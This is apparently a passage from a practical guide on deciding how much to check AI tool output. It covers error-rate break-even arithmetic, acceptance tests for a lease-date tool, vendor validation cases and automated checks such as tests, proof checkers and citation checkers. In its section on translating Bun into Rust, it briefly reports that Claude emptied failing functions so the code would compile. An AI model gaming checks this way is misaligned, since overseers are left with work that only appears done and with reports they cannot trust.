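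Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. If the checker in the example thinks the tool is ten times more accurate than it is, they save about 12 minutes per task, but the net loss is up to 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Thinking the tool is ten times less accurate than it is wastes only about 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

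Lijo tested part of this on an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. The model caught every error when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt put the rate at 3 per cent instead, the model checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a mistake. The experiment used one model, with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so it is only weak evidence about how people behave.

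### When one error could be a catastrophe

The £500 in the lease example is an average, and very different risks can have the same average. Suppose 999 wrong dates in 1,000 do no harm because someone spots them later, while the other one makes a client miss a break date and costs £500,000. The average loss is still £500. With 20 errors a month, the firm should expect a loss that size about once every four years. It might go three years without one, conclude that errors are harmless and stop checking.

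Over five years the unchecked tool has a 70 per cent chance of causing at least one such loss, and full checking reduces this to 21 per cent. If an update then lowered the tool's error rate to 0.5 per cent, checking would not be worthwhile under the break-even formula. The chance of a £500,000 loss would then be 26 per cent, which may be unacceptable to a firm that could not survive such a loss. The formula is suitable only for losses that the firm can absorb many times over.

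Such errors are uncommon but do occur. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had AI models do professional tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare the results with human work. Other experts reviewed the cases where the first group had preferred the human's work to that of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model. They rated about 3 per cent of these AI failures as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The study's estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

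The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider any reasonably foreseeable failure, even an unlikely one such as a power cut. A property firm could do the same by listing the leases on which a wrong date would be ruinous and having two people read each one, whatever the tool's error rate. The firm should also count losses to clients and tenants, or it will check too little. Professional rules may also require a check that the formula does not justify.

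### Why some outputs are cheap to check

The clerk can check a date for £3 because the tool gives the page number, so he or she only has to open the lease and compare. If the tool reports that a lease has no break date, the clerk has to read the whole lease to be sure, as he or she would without the tool. If that costs £30, the break-even error rate is ten times higher, at 7.5 per cent. A firm may want to treat "no date found" as a separate kind of output, with its own error rate and checking cost.

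A difficult task can be easy to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how new a task is from how far a machine can check the result. A new algorithm is hard to write, but with a good set of tests, the AI tool can check its own work and correct it. Someone has to read a standard business report if there are no tests for it, even though it is easy to write. Research and business strategy take the most human effort because they are both new and hard to check.

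Much of the effort of checking goes into following an argument, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026). A reader can skim a scientific paper and see that it looks plausible, but every reader who wants to know whether it is reliable has to reconstruct the reasoning. Facts scattered across a text also take work to check, because the checker has to find a source for each. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of checking by running AI fact-checkers on articles of AI-written misinformation. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 US cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents, mostly for web searches. A person doing the same searches would cost far more.

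How much to check also depends on whether the tool had access to a source. In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) tells students to check every reference a chatbot produces from memory. When a tool extracts information from a paper it has access to, he considers a 25 per cent sample enough. The distinction is sound, although the hallucination rate of 30 to 50 per cent he gives for references comes from older work. A 25 per cent sample can catch at most a quarter of the errors, so its main use is to show whether the remaining outputs are good enough to use unchecked.

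### How long people spend checking

*GDPval* has the broadest measurement. Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average, and monitoring software showed that they spent 109 minutes assessing an AI's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that an expert who reviews the AI's work, and redoes the task whenever that work is worse than a human's, would finish only 1.12 times faster than one working alone. With GPT-4o, an older model, the expert would have been slower than without AI.

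These figures are probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, since an expert would not redo work that is slightly worse than a colleague's but good enough to use. They also ignore the time that firms already spend reviewing human work. More accurate models will reduce the time spent redoing work, but not the 109 minutes spent on review. Lijo calculates that even if every attempt were perfect, an expert who reviewed them all at this pace could work at most 3.6 times faster.

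Researchers have studied programmers most closely, with mixed results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in early 2025 and found that they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. *What to Cut?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed the delay to reviewing and correcting the AI's code. It also cites an earlier study in which programmers spent 22.4 per cent of their time verifying an AI's suggestions. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's data, developers spent 14.9 minutes on fixes after a colleague's review if they had been allowed AI and 9.7 minutes if they had not, but the difference could be due to chance. In a second METR study, nine returning developers were about 18 per cent faster with AI by late 2025, though METR warned that the study's developers and tasks may not be typical.

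As AI tools produce more code, reading all of it becomes less practical. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 per cent of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what AI agents write. About half said it was difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 38 per cent relied on automated tests to review the agents' code, although tests are one of the few checks that take little more effort for a large change than for a small one.

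Reports of time saved often leave out the checking. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents typically completed audit documents in 7 to 12 minutes, against an estimated 2 to 12 hours for human auditors. The human estimates exclude senior review and rework, so the gap does not measure how much time an audit firm would save. In an experiment that Lijo reanalysed, management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly finished in 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60 per cent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 per cent of those without AI. Lijo calculated that the time saved was worthwhile only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

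## Testing an AI tool before relying on it

The firm in the lease example can use a reference set to measure the error rate that the break-even formula requires. Such an acceptance test can also show whether the tool is good enough to use unchecked, if the firm decides beforehand what counts as an error and how many errors it will accept.

### Defining the task and grading the errors

The task "find the break date" is too vague to test. Some leases let the tenant leave on one fixed date and others on any date after the third year, and a later letter may have changed either. The firm might define the task as finding the earliest date on which the tenant may end the lease, according to the signed lease and any amendments in the file. It could then list the possible errors: a wrong date, a date for a lease that has none, and "no date found" for a lease that has one.

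The last of these is an error of omission. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, points out in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that a reviewer can find such an error only by redoing the work. In a test, someone has already done the work, so omissions are as easy to count as other errors.

Errors also differ in severity. If the tool gives a break date six months too early, someone opens the lease sooner than necessary and finds the mistake. If the date is six months too late, the client may lose the right to leave. The firm could accept a few early dates but no late ones. It should set these limits before the test, because a manager who wants the tool and has seen the results can easily find a reason to call an error minor.

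### Building the reference set

The firm should draw the leases at random from its recent work. Two people read each lease independently, without seeing the tool's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. The firm also records the tool's version and settings and the kinds of document in the set, since the result applies only to those.

Public test questions are a weak test of an AI tool, partly because the model may have seen them in training. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested ten models on a public set of legal questions. Each question gives a passage from a court opinion and five statements, and the model picks the statement that describes what an earlier court decided. When Demir gave the models only the earlier case's citation instead of the passage, the best model still chose correctly 74 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing, so it evidently knew many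 of the cases. Replacing the names and citations in the passages with fictitious ones lowered scores by less than 6 points. This suggests that the models did not depend on recognising the case, but they may still have seen the passages before.

The set also needs enough leases with no break date. Demir removed the correct statement from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these" to all of them. The six ordinary language models still picked a wrong statement in 38 to 86 per cent of the altered questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of them, had answered 88 per cent of the original questions correctly, and that score did not reveal the problem.

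The provider should not see the test answers, because it could then adjust the tool until it passed without making it any better on other leases. This can also happen unintentionally if the firm reports its failed cases and the provider fixes those, so the firm then needs fresh leases for the next test.

### Running and scoring the test

Each lease should go through the tool several times, with the settings the firm will use in practice. Running 400 leases three times still tests only 400 leases, because a confusing layout will probably cause errors on every run. The firm can decide in advance to calculate the error rate from the first run and use the others to measure repeatability. If the three answers differ on 12 leases, the tool got each of those leases wrong at least once, even if the first run was right.

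A spreadsheet can check dates against the answer key, but longer answers need human graders, who sometimes disagree. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) had a second person regrade 48 answers without seeing the first grades. The grades matched for 85.4 per cent of the answers, which the researchers considered substantial agreement for legal work. But if graders disagree on about one answer in seven, a test cannot show that a tool's error rate is below 1 per cent. A firm that needs such a low rate should test for something narrower, such as whether each cited case exists.

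### How many leases the test needs

By the formula used earlier for rare faults, a tool with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting all n leases in the test right. If it does, the firm can rule out any error rate that would make a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate it cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a tool makes no errors in a test on n leases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3/n. The true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 leases without an error, or 1 per cent after 300.

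In the lease example, checking costs more than it saves when the tool's error rate is below 0.75 per cent. To show that the rate is that low, the firm needs to test the tool on 398 leases and find no errors. If an uncaught error cost £5,000 instead of £500, the firm would need almost 4,000 error-free leases.

A test that allows no errors will often reject good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent is good enough to use unchecked. But its chance of getting all 398 leases right is 0.995³⁹⁸, or about 14 per cent, so the firm would reject it about six times out of seven.

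A larger test can allow some errors. If the tool makes k errors in n leases, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer errors is 5 per cent:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i leases from n. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) gives the bound. For low error rates, the bound is about 4.7/n after one error, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. One error in 398 leases raises the bound from 0.75 to about 1.2 per cent.

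Each test in the following table gives a tool with an error rate of 0.75 per cent about a 5 per cent chance of passing. They differ in how often they pass better tools:

| Test | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.25% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 leases, no errors allowed | 67% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 1,400 leases, up to 5 errors | over 99% | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 6,500 leases, up to 37 errors | over 99% | over 99% | 81% | 5% |

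The middle test is reasonable if the firm expects the tool to be much better than break-even. Recognising a tool at 0.5 per cent takes more leases than the firm handles in six months. On the earlier figures, rejecting that tool costs the firm about £1,000 a month in unnecessary checking, which may be less than the larger test would cost.

A firm that already has a clerk checking every date can collect results as it goes and reach 1,400 leases in six weeks. But the clerk catches only 80 per cent of wrong dates, so the firm has to divide its upper bound on the error rate by 0.8. It then needs 498 leases with no error found, instead of 398, to show that the error rate is below 0.75 per cent.

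Before testing starts, the firm must fix the number of leases in the test and the number of errors allowed. If it keeps repeating the 398-lease test on new leases until the tool passes, a tool with a 0.75 per cent error rate has a 40 per cent chance of passing within ten attempts. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so two hundred leases on one landlord's standard form provide much less evidence than two hundred leases with different wording.

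Each group of documents needs its own bound on the error rate. If 80 of the 398 leases are scans, a test that finds no errors shows only that the error rate on scans is below 3.7 per cent. The firm should state the type of document, how the sample was drawn and the number of errors along with the bound, for example: "On 1,400 typed leases drawn at random from this spring's work, the tool gave 4 wrong dates, so we are 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such leases is below 0.7 per cent."

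### Passing a demonstration

Many buyers see a tool work on one document and go no further. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much such a demonstration can miss. The study covers six tasks from regulated finance, including copying fields from fund documents and reconciliation, which here meant checking whether a closing balance follows from a list of transactions. Ahuja gave each task to four models in three set-ups:

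- The plain set-up only told the model to do the task.
- The second also told it to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each item, and to decline if the document gave no answer.
- The third added self-verification, in which the model compared its own output with the source and corrected it.

This made 72 configurations. Ahuja ran each one three times and scored 5,093 items in all.

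A configuration passed the demonstration standard if it got every item right in a single run on one case. The production standard required at least 99 per cent of items to be right across all cases and runs, identical output from identical input, and at least 95 per cent of cited passages to appear in the source. The stated confidence also had to distinguish right items from wrong ones. Ahuja measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right item was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The standard required an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

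Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard. Many of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard had more than one problem: 22 were not accurate enough, 15 gave uninformative confidence estimates, 8 gave inconsistent output and 6 cited passages that did not exist. Three of the 25 were accurate enough and failed only because their output changed between runs.

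One model was right on 92.7 per cent of items overall but only 31.9 per cent of reconciliation items. It did about as well as chance when asked whether the balance was correct, and much worse when asked for the missing amount. A buyer who saw it answer one yes-or-no question correctly would have had no reason to suspect it was weak at reconciliation. All the models were almost perfect at copying fixed fields, the task most like reading lease dates, but a script had generated those documents and they were cleaner than real ones.

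Ahuja also worked out what share of the items a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors within 1 per cent. The reviewer starts with the items where the model's confidence is lowest and stops at a threshold. Ahuja set this threshold using half the cases and then applied it to the other half.

| Set-up | Items right | Share a person must check | Stayed within the 1% limit | Average time |
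|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| With self-verification | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain set-up gives no confidence levels, so its output needs full checking only if the reviewer has no other way to decide what to check. The lease firm could decide by document type, checking the scans and skipping the typed leases.

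Self-verification took 2.3 times as long as the plain set-up and did not make the answers more accurate, although slightly more of the cited passages were real. The table shows that self-verification broke the error limit in four configurations and the second set-up broke it in three, although Ahuja's abstract describes self-verification as the only set-up that failed to hold the limit. The 44 per cent figure is also doubtful. Ahuja calculated that even a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors were would have to check 47 per cent to stay within the limit, so the lower figure probably comes partly from letting too many errors through.

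This is a single study by an independent researcher, who chose the thresholds and acknowledges that they represent one practitioner's view. More configurations might have passed if the accuracy threshold had been 95 per cent instead of 99. The gap between 92.7 and 31.9 per cent does not depend on any threshold, and it is the best reason in the study for a firm to test its own task separately.

A tool's stated confidence also needs testing. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three chatbots answered 60 questions on Indian contract law and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 on 6.7 per cent of the questions, Perplexity on 15 per cent and Meta AI on 31.7 per cent. These rates are rough because there were so few questions. ChatGPT's 6.7 per cent represents four answers, and its true rate could be nearly 15 per cent. In a pilot for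 Demir's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91 per cent when it picked a statement even though none was correct. Ignoring answers with a confidence below 90 per cent removed many of these errors, but Demir notes that a user can find a suitable cut-off only by testing the tool on questions with known answers.

### When the answer key is wrong

One answer in Ahuja's answer key was wrong. The task was to classify a client under European investment rules, which give large companies less protection than ordinary customers. The client's figures fell just below every size threshold, but the key treated them as meeting the thresholds. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key.

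Ahuja had built several automatic checks, including a second program that recalculated every statistic by a different method. They all passed because they compared the results with the answer key and could not detect errors in it. Ahuja found the error only after investigating an implausible result. The study now derives its answers a second time from the finished documents where possible, but this doesn't work for answers that depend on legal judgement.

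Test sets taken from earlier research can have the same problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) reused 300 statements that language models had made about court decisions. The original researchers had marked each statement right or wrong based on whether two outputs from a model agreed, without looking up the case. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 by hand against Westlaw, a legal database, and corrected the marks. They could confirm only 42 as right.

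Even a small error rate in the key matters when the firm needs a very accurate tool. If the key is wrong for one lease in 200, a perfect tool will appear to make 7 errors in 1,400 and fail a test that allows 5. The firm should therefore reread the lease whenever the tool and the key disagree. This won't catch leases where both give the same wrong answer, so someone should also reread a random sample of the leases where they agree.

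### Why a provider's figures may not transfer

Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, also offers a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it about four times in five. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis.

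The main reason was that Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted, because those are of little use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had tested something that mattered less to the hospital, which is a failure of validation in the sense used here.

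The same model can also perform differently from one hospital to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 patients, and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of the company's figures, but its model for detecting patients who are getting worse performed about as Epic had reported.

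Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, broadly in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own patients. Epic's figures were sound this time, but a hospital still couldn't have used them to choose the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one health system had to set that score at 14 and another at 37, so the first would have missed many more patients if it had copied the second's setting.

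Test results also depend on what is scored. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four, the AUC was 0.90 when the researchers scored each hospital stay once and 0.76 when they scored every prediction made during the stay. A buyer who sees only the higher number could expect too much from each alert.

### Error rates of legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its legal research tool, and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, claimed that its tool did not make up facts. These tools search a legal database, then give the model the documents they find. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of them on 202 questions, which they had registered publicly beforehand so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did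 not support it.

By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 per cent of them accurately. Westlaw's tool answered about 42 per cent accurately and hallucinated on a third. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60 per cent of the questions. Someone comparing only hallucination rates would have thought these two tools about equally good.

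LexisNexis's claim was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case by another judge. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes a lawyer who told a court that he had relied on the company's assurance of accurate citations, and who was fined $3,500.

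The 17 to 33 per cent range applies to products that the providers have since replaced or updated. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* advises reading the study with caution for this reason. It also cites a federal appeals court that in April 2026 found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, one of the newer tools. That brief shows that errors still happen, but a single case can't be used to estimate how often.

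A later test produced better results. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), law firms wrote 200 research questions with model answers, and the company asked ChatGPT and three specialist tools each question at least three times. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which tool had produced them. The tools scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, were 74 to 78 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for lawyers working without AI. Vals AI did not show the providers the questions. It discarded one question because of a wording mistake that most of the tools had flagged.

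These scores include partial credit, so 80 per cent accuracy does not mean that one answer in five was wrong, and the scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures. The results may also look better than they should because Vals AI let providers withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major provider took part and then kept its results private. The market leaders are all missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, so a firm that uses their tools learns nothing about them from this test.

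Newer models are not always better at a particular task. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. The share of false citations fell from around 25 per cent for early models to 1.23 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A firm that had tested the 2024 model and relied on the result a year later would have got more than five times as many false citations as it expected, so firms have to test again after an update.

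## Automated checks against rules, tests and sources

An AI tool that makes too many errors to use unchecked may still be useful if something catches them afterwards. In the lease example, a clerk's check costs £3. A program's check might cost a penny, and by the break-even formula it would be worth running even if the tool misread only one lease in 5,000 and the program caught only one in five of the wrong dates. The program needs something outside the model to compare the output with, such as a calendar, a set of tests, a library database or the lease itself.

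### Format and arithmetic rules

The simplest programs apply fixed rules. A spreadsheet could require that every date exists in the calendar, that the break date falls between the start and end of the lease, and that the start date plus the length of the lease gives the end date. If a lease breaks one of these rules, at least one entry or the rule itself is wrong. If it breaks none, the entries are consistent but may still be wrong. For example, if a tool misreads a break date of 24 June 2028 as 24 June 2029 in a lease that runs until 2035, the entries can still pass all three rules.

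Rules take almost no effort to run, but someone has to write them correctly. A ten-year lease that starts on 25 March 2020 usually ends on 24 March 2030, the day before the anniversary. If a rule calculates the end date as 25 March, it will flag every correct end date for such leases and accept those that a tool has read one day late.

### A result that is hard to find and easy to check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The counterexample came from work with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so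 two different inputs can never give the same output.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes out the map in full. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant, which is −2 at every point, and then finding two inputs with the same output. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for instance, the third number of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

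Finding the map was much harder. Its determinant could have had terms up to the 18th degree, so 1,329 coefficients had to cancel out, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329.) Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Someone who wants to use the result doesn't need to know how Fable helped find it, or how often Fable makes mistakes in mathematics.

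A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof checker Isabelle to check the counterexample within a day of its announcement, and others checked it on the same day with Lean, another proof checker. Most proofs are too long to check by hand that quickly.

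A proof checker gives near certainty, but only about the exact statement written in its formal language. Suppose a firm wants proof that a program calculates notice dates correctly, and states the requirement as "the notice date is always earlier than the break date". A program that always returns 1 January 1900 would meet that requirement. Writing the statement and the proof in formal language also takes work, and for many outputs, such as a letter of advice, nobody knows how to write the requirement formally.

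### Running code against tests

The usual way to check code is to run it on inputs with known answers. Suppose an AI tool writes a function that takes a break date and returns the last day for giving six months' notice. A test might check that it returns 30 March for a break date of 30 September.

A property-based test states something that must be true for every input, and a program then checks it against thousands of random inputs. For example, the test might state that the notice date must fall in the calendar month six months before the break date. The program will soon try a break date of 31 August. Six months earlier would be 31 February, which doesn't exist, and a function that doesn't handle this correctly can return 3 March. The test then fails, revealing the error even though nobody had thought of that case.

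A metamorphic test compares the outputs for two related inputs, so it works even if nobody knows the right answer for either. For example, adding a blank page to the front of a lease should not change the break date that a tool reads from it. If the date changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but both may be wrong even if it stays the same.

One of the largest tests of AI-written code so far was the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the new version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Before accepting the new version, Sumner confirmed that every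 test passed on all six platforms and that none had been skipped.

This is strong evidence that the new version does what the old one did in the situations the tests cover. Outside them, Sumner's team found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. They have fixed all of them. Four examples show what the tests had missed:

- A line of code did some necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the work stopped there, while the developers' own version was fine.
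- Claude had left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit.
- Certain text files with an odd number of bytes made the program crash.
- A stray "r" appeared after the names of software packages in one menu.

One test failed because the new Rust version of Bun could read a file that the old version could not. The file had tables nested 25,000 deep, and the test would pass only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version needed less memory to handle the nesting, so it read the file. Whoever wrote the test had treated a limitation of the old program as a requirement.

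An AI tool may also pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile (translate into a form the computer can run), Claude emptied some of the functions that caused errors. Sumner had to add a rule against such workarounds. For the same reason, a firm should not let a tool edit the tests it has to pass.

After the translation, Sumner's team began feeding random inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. This led to about 15 proposed fixes in 100 billion runs. The AI work cost around $165,000, including reviews by other copies of Claude but not counting the years of work that went into the tests. A firm without such tests would have to write them first.

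### How a citation checker works

References are suited to automatic lookup because most published papers are in public databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites an audit in The Lancet which found that the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, used automatic checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026).

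Looking up a link is not enough to verify a reference. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes 100 fabricated references found in papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. Some listed authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith", but others combined details from several real papers or gave a real identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper.

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, built a checker that compares all the details. One of their examples of a fabricated reference is a 2016 paper by Farnsworth and Qanzar called "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". Their checker would process it like this:

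1. Extract the details. The program separates the authors, year, title and link.
2. Retrieve candidates. It can look up the link first. It then searches three scholarly databases for the title and, if necessary, the web. It measures similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, so eight changes in an 80-character title make the two 90 per cent similar. Since the paper doesn't exist, the search should find nothing, or only a paper with a very different title.
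3. Compare the details. A language model sees the reference next to the best candidate and scores the match from 0 to 10. It does not have to remember whether the paper exists. An unrelated candidate should score close to 0.
4. Classify the reference. A score of at least 7.25 means an exact match, and a score below 1.25 means a fabrication. Anything in between is a real paper with some wrong details. Farnsworth and Qanzar should come out as a fabrication.

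If a link leads to a real paper with a different title, a second model reviews the result. A simple format rule would also have caught this reference, because its link combines a number dated 2016 with a subject prefix that the preprint server stopped using for new papers in 2007.

Khajavi and colleagues chose the cut-offs for the checker, CiteCheck, using 190 references and tested them on another 792. CiteCheck classified 88.9 per cent correctly. Most of its mistakes were about whether a real paper's details were right. Its score for fabrications implies only about nine errors, misses and false alarms combined, in a test with some 260 fabricated references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 70.1 per cent correctly from memory and 81.6 per cent with web search. CiteCheck's search took 8.7 seconds per reference on average. Fabrications took 13 seconds because it tends to try more sources before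 stopping.

These results come from physics papers, most of them on a single preprint server, and one small AI model produced all the false references. The checker may do worse in fields with poorer databases.

### Misses and false alarms

A checker can miss a false reference or flag a correct one, and many checkers reduce one error by making more of the other. Misra and Udandarao (2026) saw this in a pilot with about 200 references, reported in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs (Student Abstract)*. Looking for an exact match of title and first author caught about 65 per cent of the hallucinated references. Allowing for small differences raised this to about 75 per cent but caused false alarms from papers with similar titles and authors. When a language model then compared the candidates, about 80 per cent of the references it flagged were hallucinated. The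 pilot had only about 30 hallucinated references, so all these figures are rough.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) presents a much larger test. One part has 3,586 correct references and 2,500 false ones that the researchers altered or invented with AI models. The other has 2,889 correct references and 467 false ones from real manuscripts. In both parts, a reference to a real paper counts as false if it gets the title, an author or another important detail wrong. The researchers' own checker reuses earlier results where it can, then searches the web, and checks scholarly databases only for references that are still unresolved.

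| Checker | Missed, artificial errors | False alarms, artificial set | Missed, real errors | False alarms, real set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6% | 0% | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 27.6% | 17.4% | 27.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 93.8% | 25.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the first set and almost half of those in the second. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent, but for several checkers they are not. A buyer should therefore give more weight to the results on real errors. CiteAudit had the best results on those errors, though its developers also designed the test.

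Badalova and Mayr tested five other tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, of which 33 had problems. RefChecker missed one of the 33 but flagged 36 of the 71 correct references. HalluCiteChecker missed 15 of the 33 and flagged 20 correct references. The tools often misread references in PDF files, or could not find a real work because their databases didn't include it.

False alarms matter because most references are real. Suppose 10 references in 1,000 are false and a checker does as well as CiteAudit did on the real set. It will flag nine or ten of the false references and about 51 correct ones, so roughly five flags in six will be wrong. The checker still saves work, since a person has to look up about 60 references instead of 1,000, but nobody should accuse an author based on a flag alone.

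Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, reduce this risk with a third category for references that the evidence does not settle, such as one to a blog post or one that gives an author's nickname. Their checker, CiteTracer, wrongly labelled 34 of 1,023 correct references as hallucinated when it received them as structured data, and 69 of 1,015 when it read them from a PDF. In each case, it missed two of more than 1,100 false references. On 807 fabricated references from papers that ICLR had rejected, it flagged 796 and put the other 11 in the third category. This last test contained no correct references, so it could not measure false alarms.

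### Matching quotations

If an output quotes a source, a program can search the source for the quoted words. It should first make spaces, quotation marks and hyphens uniform, or a word split across two lines will cause a false alarm. The search takes a fraction of a second if the firm has the full text. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used this method to check every quotation that an AI tool reported.

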